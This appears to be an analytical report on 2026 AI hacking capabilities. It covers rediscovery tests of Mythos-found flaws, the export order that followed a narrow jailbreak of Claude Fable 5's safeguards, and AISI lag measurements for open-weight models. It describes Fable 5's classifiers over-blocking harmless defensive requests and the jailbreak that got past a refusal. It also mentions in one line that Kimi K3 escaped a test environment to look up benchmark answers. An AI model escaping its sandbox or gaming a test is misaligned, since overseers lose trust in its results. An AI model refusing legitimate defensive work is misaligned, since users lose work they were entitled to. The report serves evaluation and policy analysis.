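| Fort, first test | One function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | One function | At least 34 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Semgrep | One file | 2 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 runs |
| David and Gervais | One file and search tools | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | One file, inside the scanner | 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |

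Semgrep and AISLE got different results for whole files, but they had also given the models different tasks. AISLE's scanner marked where outside data enters the file, used prompts tuned to memory errors and allowed the model to list many suspected flaws. Semgrep used a plain prompt and gave full credit only for the main finding. An attacker or defender with a decent scanner would get a result closer to AISLE's on a simple flaw like FreeBSD's. No setup in the table made the OpenBSD flaw easy to find.

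*Will It Mythos?* (2026), from the blog *I've done some things*, tested models on a wider set of nine flaws that Anthropic credits to Mythos. The blogger told each model which file to examine, let it read the rest of the code, and ran it once per flaw. Among the models that completed the set, the highest score was four, reached by GPT-5.5 and two cheaper models, Xiaomi's MiMo and the open-weight Gemma 4, although Gemma 4 had extra attempts because its server kept crashing. GPT-5.5 Pro found two of four before it used up its $100 budget.

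Before the benchmark, the blogger had checked that several models could identify each of the nine flaws when shown where it was and told what to look for. When told only that a flaw was somewhere around a given file, the best models found four of the nine. With one run per flaw, that result is consistent with a true success rate from about 14% to 79%, so the order of the models means almost nothing. The models also had internet access and could have looked the flaws up, though the blogger saw no sign of it.

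All of these rediscovery tests are biased in favour of Mythos because they use flaws that Mythos found. A list of flaws that GPT-5.5 had found would make GPT-5.5 look better. Mythos also had many more attempts. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000, while most models in these tests had between one and eight tries. A low score for a public model therefore isn't good evidence that Mythos would have done better under the same conditions. Cloudflare ran Mythos and other leading models through the same harness, and the others found a fair number of the same bugs. Mythos stood out for its ability to prove that a bug was exploitable.

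### Fort and the critics

A penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) reviewed the sceptics' case in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* The essay objects that the OpenBSD prompt revealed too much, that the FreeBSD flaw is a textbook case, and that commentators cited AISLE's work for far more than it showed. It also mentions AISLE's commercial interest. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer who cited AISLE's research when calling Mythos marketing hype, turned out to be an adviser to the company.

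These criticisms are mostly right, but the essay exaggerates in saying that Semgrep's models mostly failed even when given the function. They mostly succeeded on the FreeBSD flaw.

Fort had conceded much of this in the original post, which describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. Fort argued that isolating code is the scanner's job, since a program can cut a codebase into pieces and show a model every piece without anyone knowing in advance where the flaw is. I think this is a good answer to the complaint about isolation, but it makes false alarms the main drawback. It also doesn't answer the complaint about hints, since nobody can write a hint about a flaw they haven't found. The scanner's automatic briefings partly replace hints. They were enough for FreeBSD, but there is no evidence that they were enough for OpenBSD.

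Fort's later replies rely on AISLE's record. In June, he claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company matched Mythos at finding flaws, but said explicitly that the claim did not cover writing exploits. AISLE had over 200 CVEs, the public catalogue entries for confirmed vulnerabilities, and credit for 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. Anthropic's only credit in the April release was for a flaw that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. On FreeBSD, the two companies had three flaws each.

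curl provided a neater comparison. On 24 August, Daniel Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in the program and that OpenAI's Codex Security had an empty list too. AISLE then sent in 29 reports. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, six of them became CVEs within days, all of low severity. In an earlier reply to the forum essay, Fort had already listed six other curl flaws that Mythos missed, including the oldest ever found there.

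The maintainers confirmed that these flaws were real, so AISLE's commercial interest matters less here than in its choice of benchmarks. The record is strong evidence that a specialised system can find flaws Mythos has missed, but much weaker evidence about small models, because AISLE used its full system, with the security expertise built into it. The number of flaws credited to each company also depends on where it looked and how much it spent, and Fort acknowledges that Anthropic may have findings it hasn't published.

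### Recognising a flaw and exploiting it

AISLE told seven small models about FreeBSD's defences and asked whether an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they reasoned fairly well. Fort then described an obstacle that Mythos had overcome when it wrote its working exploit. None of the models found Mythos's solution. Several suggested alternatives that looked plausible, but nobody ran them, and AISLE never tested whether the models could build an attack. Fort thought this kind of inventive step might be where Mythos differed, and expected the gap to narrow if the models had tools.

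These experiments therefore support only a narrow equivalence between these models and Mythos. When shown the right function, many cheap and open models can recognise a simple flaw that Mythos found, and a few can explain a subtle one if they also get a hint. Cheap models running inside a good scanner can find some real flaws in a large codebase, but they also raise many false alarms. None of the experiments shows a small model finding the OpenBSD flaw without help, or finding any flaw and turning it into a working attack by itself.

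The second half of that was out of date for large open-weight models by September, when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on 100 exploit-writing tasks. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for Opus 4.6, according to the results that Willison (2026) quotes.

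## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. On 9 June 2026, it released two successors, Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing for defensive work.

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two names therefore distinguish products by their safeguards, which are much stricter on Fable 5, rather than by their level of ability. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have access to much the same hacking ability as a Mythos 5 user.

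Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers that block hacking requests. They stop requests that look harmful, requests that could be either harmful or defensive, and many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a whole class of harmful tasks, but Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour.

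### Eighteen days

Amazon, a Glasswing partner that has invested billions in Anthropic, found a way around some of the safeguards within days and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

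The next day, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down. In the first call, they gave no details and set a 90-minute deadline, according to a source close to the company cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

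| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners | Available |
| 12 June | Off worldwide | Off worldwide | Not covered by the order |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for listed organisations | Not covered |
| 30 June | Controls lifted, back on 1 July | Controls lifted, still limited to vetted US organisations | Not covered |

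Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese open-weight model, which a US export order couldn't have recalled anyway.

Access partly returned on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 under it. For several days, some organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who had access, since it knew who the Mythos 5 users were and couldn't know who might use Fable 5.

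Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had added a new classifier to Fable 5 and promised the government earlier access to its future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model, so the ability itself remained.

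### What the letter relied on

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without publishing a threshold. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the rules required none.

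*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examined the order's two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog described the use of this rule as odd because it concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered every foreigner.

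Two other parts of the order were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The order also contradicted the department's advice to companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export. By the order's reasoning, the government could restrict almost any AI service that foreigners use over the internet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

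Neither legal ground included a measure of hacking ability, and Lutnick didn't explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) came closest to stating a capability level. The official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This is a capability threshold of a sort, but it is defined by comparison with a named model, without specifying which tests another model would have to match Mythos on, or how closely.

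The government applied similar caution to one other developer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after Washington asked it to. This was a request rather than an order, made before a general release, and it also concerned a company's newest and most capable model.

### Anthropic's comparison with eight other models

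Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results on other models.

Many less capable models identified the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic tested those three and five others (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) on the exploit, and all eight could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. The exploit must be fairly easy, because Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model from 2025 and Opus 4.6 had almost never managed a working Firefox exploit.

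Anthropic had a lot to gain from this result. It had just filed confidentially to go public, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic's post also omits the number of attempts, the harness and how much each model had been told about where to look, all of which strongly affect such comparisons.

Some support comes from Katie Moussouris, the one outsider known to have read Amazon's report. Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws, describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had tested open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and had also run an Opus model on the same material. Testing with known and planted flaws is a reasonable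 way to check whether a safeguard holds, but it gives little evidence of whether a model can find flaws that nobody has found before.

On the flaws in Amazon's report, then, Fable 5 did nothing that several unrestricted models couldn't do. The comparison doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 or Haiku 4.5 is Fable 5's equal at hacking in general, and Anthropic didn't claim that it did. In the same post, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model.

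### The government's case

The government's argument starts from that last claim. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's lead on AI, gave his account the day after the order. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner had got past the guardrails that separate the consumer product from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the product, and "reluctantly" issued the order after he refused. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious.

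On this view, it doesn't matter much that Haiku 4.5 could repeat the demonstration. The same jailbreak is worse on a stronger model, and getting past Fable 5's safeguards gives someone the abilities of Mythos 5 rather than those of GPT-5.5. A single demonstration, like a test score, also sets only a lower bound on what a bypass can unlock. Amazon's researchers may have stopped at easy flaws because those were the ones they had put in the test.

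Anthropic had also supplied much of the evidence for this argument. It had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and that Fable 5 was safe because of its safeguards. An official who believed both statements and then heard that the safeguards had failed had good reason to act before anyone knew how serious the failure was.

Officials also presented the order as temporary and blamed Anthropic for it. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports one official as saying that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* reports that another official told Politico that export controls were a "last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Sources close to Anthropic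 denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. If it did refuse, that would help explain why the order named its products, because the government had no comparable dispute with OpenAI.

The public evidence for the central claim is thin. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon's experts had jailbroken Fable 5, and the outlet wrote that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger product's full hacking abilities. No published result shows that a workaround did this. The official who first explained the order to Axios said that a company claimed to have jailbroken "Mythos", but the safeguards in Amazon's report were Fable 5's. The two accounts describe the same event only if the bypass exposed the abilities that those safeguards were meant to block, and that is disputed.

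The government's reasons for including Mythos 5 are even less clear. Its users were vetted organisations that already had most of its abilities, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports one possible reason. An unnamed source said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

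Kessler told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests leading models.

### Objections from security experts and Congress

Moussouris argued that there had been no real bypass. The requests were the kind that people defending their own software make every day, and turning the answers into test scripts had taken several manual steps. She thought that removing this behaviour would make the model worse at defence, and that US export controls could not remove it from foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

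She knows the subject well. She spent years renegotiating an international agreement whose controls on "intrusion software" had accidentally covered ordinary defensive work, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and "no bypass" goes a little too far, because Fable 5 at first refused to examine the code and the researchers then got the help another way. Anthropic more accurately describes the finding as a minor jailbreak that reached into the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless.

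More than 100 security professionals, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Signatories included executives from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*. The letter's signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They said that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the reported results. They also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so the order took tools from defenders while rivals caught up.

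The letter is good evidence of how working defenders saw the order, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak. Moussouris mentions that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed. The phrase "not uniquely good" is also hard to reconcile with the test results. Epoch AI had put even the April version of Mythos well ahead of the trend, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was better than every other model. The signatories had better support for their narrower claim that this jailbreak had shown nothing unusual.

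Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected to how the government had made the decision. He told CyberScoop that export restrictions on leading models might sometimes be warranted but needed clear rules and "consistent standards". He suspected that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and the Pentagon later declared the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. The technical argument doesn't depend on the motive, which the public record doesn't establish.

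In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration again. In their letter, published in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they acknowledge that the government may have been responding to real security concerns. Among other questions, they ask how officials will distinguish isolated jailbreaks from unacceptable capabilities while treating developers with comparable capabilities alike. The order had named products without making that distinction or treating comparable developers alike, and the only published comparison of abilities came from the company it restricted.

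### The new classifier

Anthropic trained another classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

A 99% block rate is less protection than it sounds against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, and repeated tries would give Anthropic's monitoring more to detect. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to help detect such attempts. It also says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, and other ways of asking might get through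 more or less often.

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Fable 5's safeguards already had a reputation for blocking too much, and security workers had joked about them on launch day. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that defenders would now get a weaker model for everyday work. She wrote that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5, so those that most needed help would get the least. She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders.

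Anthropic itself says Opus 4.8 can find the flaws described in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit. A blocked user therefore still ends up with a model that has the ability that prompted the order, so the classifier does little to keep anyone from that ability. The classifier does make sense as a way to keep people from the stronger abilities of the model underneath Fable 5, which is what the government said it was worried about.

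### What the bypass could have exposed

*The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary that is scathing about the order, compares the government's argument to worrying about a bear that has left its cage and eaten only two flowers. It grants that the worry would normally be reasonable, and proposes an experiment to see whether it applies here. The experiment would use real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos found and exploited but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't. Some people would try to exploit the software through Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, without knowing where the flaw is, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the people using Fable 5 did better, that would show that the bypass exposes something important.

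Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Its evidence is that weaker models matched the demonstration, but it reports no tests on harder targets. The government has released no technical results.

Indirect evidence suggests that the bypass would not have exposed much. mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, points out that Mythos is furthest ahead in long, autonomous network attacks. An attack with dozens of steps gives the classifiers far more to detect than a few requests about a piece of code. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so its view of the old safeguards counts against the claim that they had collapsed.

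These reasons are weaker for vulnerability discovery. A request to look for flaws can look the same from a program's owner as from an attacker, and if the model underlying Fable 5 finds subtle flaws that Opus 4.8 misses, a narrow bypass might be enough for an attacker to benefit. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's practical lead unclear in discovery and large only in exploit development, and nobody has published a comparable study of Mythos 5.

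On balance, the evidence favours the critics. The demonstration showed an ability that was already widely available, and nothing made public shows that the bypass unlocked anything more. The worry about the stronger model was still a fair reason to ask Anthropic to take Fable 5 down for a few days while CAISI and Amazon tested the bypass on harder targets. Even *The Once and Future Fable 3* says that Anthropic should have agreed to this at once and argued afterwards. But that worry was a poor reason for a worldwide licence requirement that lasted 18 days, and it was no reason to cut off the vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5.

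## How far open-weight models trail in cyber-attack tests

The security professionals who opposed the June export order warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. In December, it found that the lag was about the same, but that open-weight models had become much better at attacking simulated networks.

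### How to measure a lag

Testers give an open-weight model the same tasks as a series of closed-weight ones. They then find the earliest closed-weight model that did as well and count the months between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed-weight model with an equal or better score

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in scores, because few people know how much a 12-point gap on a hacking benchmark matters. A four-month lag means that an ability found only in closed-weight models in February was available in downloadable models in June, at least on the tested tasks.

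The method is coarse because closed-weight models come out at irregular intervals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If an open-weight model from June matches Opus 4.6, its lag is four months. If it does slightly worse and matches only Opus 4.5, its lag is seven months. Problems with the underlying scores, such as a tight token budget or too few attempts, also carry over to the lag. If no open-weight model has reached a level yet, testers know only that the lag is longer than the time since a closed-weight model reached it.

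### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's July estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Each model had five attempts, of up to 2.5 million tokens each, at each of 70 narrow tasks, which test one skill at a time. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and only eight require an expert with at least ten years' experience.

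At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models were further behind on long attacks. AISI ran each of them ten times on "The Last Ones", its 32-step attack on a company network, with 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best closed-weight models at hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore trailed the best closed-weight models on this test by at least seven months and probably more, which AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't reflect.

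AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses its way in a long attack. Irregular's results in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggest that the length of the attack is the problem. On self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 showed about the same technical depth as Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it was less reliable. On CyScenarioBench, the company's set of long attack scenarios, it often completed reconnaissance or an early break-in but never finished a scenario. The three closed-weight models did better on these scenarios.

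Press coverage in June had made GLM-5.2 sound closer to the frontier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry had found it on par with leading US models. Their benchmarks covered finding flaws and investigating security incidents, and neither task required a long attack. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) concluded that the same results supported a claim about assisted security analysis but didn't show that GLM-5.2 could write exploits as well as the Mythos models.

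AISI also reported that the lag had shrunk from a range of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the new range overlaps with the old one and is based on two models. The difference between 4 and 7 months for GLM-5.2 is also just the time between two Claude releases.

A test from late 2025 is at least consistent with the older figure. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that November. It scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and 40.0% on Cybench, two hacking benchmarks. Claude Opus 4, released in May, scored 66.7% and 46.9%, so the lag was more than five months on both. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench, well above the Chinese model. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while AISI compares open-weight models with closed-weight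 ones. Their results are similar in 2026 only because the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

### What the tests cost

The open-weight models were cheaper to run than the older closed-weight models they matched. AISI calculated the cost per task from the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed-weight model | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Cost of a 100-million-token range run |
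|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | $15.17 against $6.12 | $85 against $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 against $0.28 | $85 against $1.19 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

Running DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times on a cyber range costs as much as running Opus 4.5 once. The extra attempts help a lot on tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes solves, but don't help where it always stalls at the same step.

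### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their results within a week. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they reported that it was better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best closed-weight models, which they tested with safeguards switched off.

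One of the tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The benchmark records how far the model gets with each flaw, from causing a crash, through reading and writing memory at will, to arbitrary code execution, which means running the attacker's own code and lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never reached this last stage, while the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's result is clearer than most in this field, because zero successes in 41 make a true success rate above about 7% unlikely on flaws of this kind. When partial progress is counted, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

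On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four closed-weight models had already done so, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gives it a foothold and tells it to attack. However, one success in ten runs gives only a very uncertain estimate of how often it would succeed.

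Irregular tested its own copy of Kimi K3 and reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model was the first open-weight model to complete a CyScenarioBench scenario. No publicly evaluated model had done so by the end of 2025, and closed-weight models first did in early 2026, about half a year before Kimi K3. Irregular attributes Kimi K3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to greater reliability in keeping track of what it had already broken into and recovering from failed approaches. On FrontierCyber, where models look for new flaws in real systems, Kimi K3 made progress but, like GLM-5.2, had no confirmed success.

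### Token limits and elicitation

AISI acknowledges that its July setup probably understated the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Some security practitioners thought the effect was much larger. They said Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens and may have reached the token limit before showing its full ability. AISI counts text that the model rereads from a cache towards the limit, so one critic estimated that AISI's 100 million tokens were comparable to about 5 million in other evaluations. The same critic ranked GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.6 at security research, while AISI had placed it level with Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and lower on cyber ranges.

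The objection has some force for the ranges, where AISI had already shown that a tight token budget can hide much of a model's ability. But a larger budget would help the closed-weight models too, so it would shorten the lag only if it helped the open-weight models more. AISI tested this on narrow tasks by raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed-weight ones.

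Testing one model at a time can also overstate the lag, because an attacker can use several. The blog post *deepseek v4 thinks different* compares models on ten simulated break-ins, where a perfect score means finding and exploiting the flaw without help. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, approached the scenarios differently and so succeeded on different ones. Together they matched Claude Opus 4.7. The pair had twice the tokens of a single model, but tokens for open-weight models are cheap enough that doubling them is realistic. Ten scenarios is still a very small sample.

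### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, three months after Kimi K3. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The weights were due by 4 November.

The extra training made the model much better at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't be better at hacking than the models anyone could already download. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. K3.1 Pro scored slightly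 below the best open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%.

AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new, better-defended ranges. It had announced in July that it would test Kimi K3 as well, but by December the newer model was more informative. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it. The detailed results below come from *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

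| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus and other basic protections, 23 steps | 3 of 10 runs, step 20 on average | 2 of 10 runs, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no passwords and one vulnerable website, against patched machines | 1 of 10 runs | No full run, step 21 of 23 at best |
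| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted way in | 0 of 12 runs | 0 of 12 runs |

The models' average progress was similar on Doing Life Advanced too. With so few runs, AISI can't rule out modest differences between the models. The claim that they perform comparably rests more on average progress than on how often each one finished. The test network was cut off from the internet, a sensible precaution given that Kimi K3 had escaped from another test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers.

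K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. Among the earlier models, Kimi K3 had attempted exploits and network attacks despite its safeguards, and DeepSeek V4-Pro had refused a few narrow tasks but complied when AISI asked again.

A successful run cost about $42, but an attacker would also pay for failed runs. If failed runs cost the same, breaking into a network like Doing Life would cost about $140 on average at the measured success rate, and one like Doing Life Advanced about $420. Both figures are rough because they are based on four successful runs in total.

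AISI's earlier caveats about missing defenders and alarms also apply to the new ranges, and both versions of Doing Life contain a planted route. This time AISI didn't test exploit development, the skill in which Kimi K3 had been furthest behind.

### The same lag at a higher level

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which is why AISI says the gap has broadly held. The gap is closer to five months if measured to the date the weights were published. The estimate assumes that Mythos 5 was the first closed-weight model at this level. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new ranges in April, the lag would be more than six months.

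The table below collects the lags from AISI's tests. The two for Kimi K3 apply AISI's method to scores that it published separately.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed-weight match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones", average progress | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
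| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones", average progress | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | "The Last Ones", average progress | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | "The Last Ones", first full run | Claude Mythos Preview | About 3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Zero Energy | No match yet | Unknown |

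A single figure for Kimi K3's lag would hide how it varies by measure, even on one cyber range. Its average progress was similar to that of Opus 4.6, but it also completed the range once, which only Mythos Preview and later models had done.

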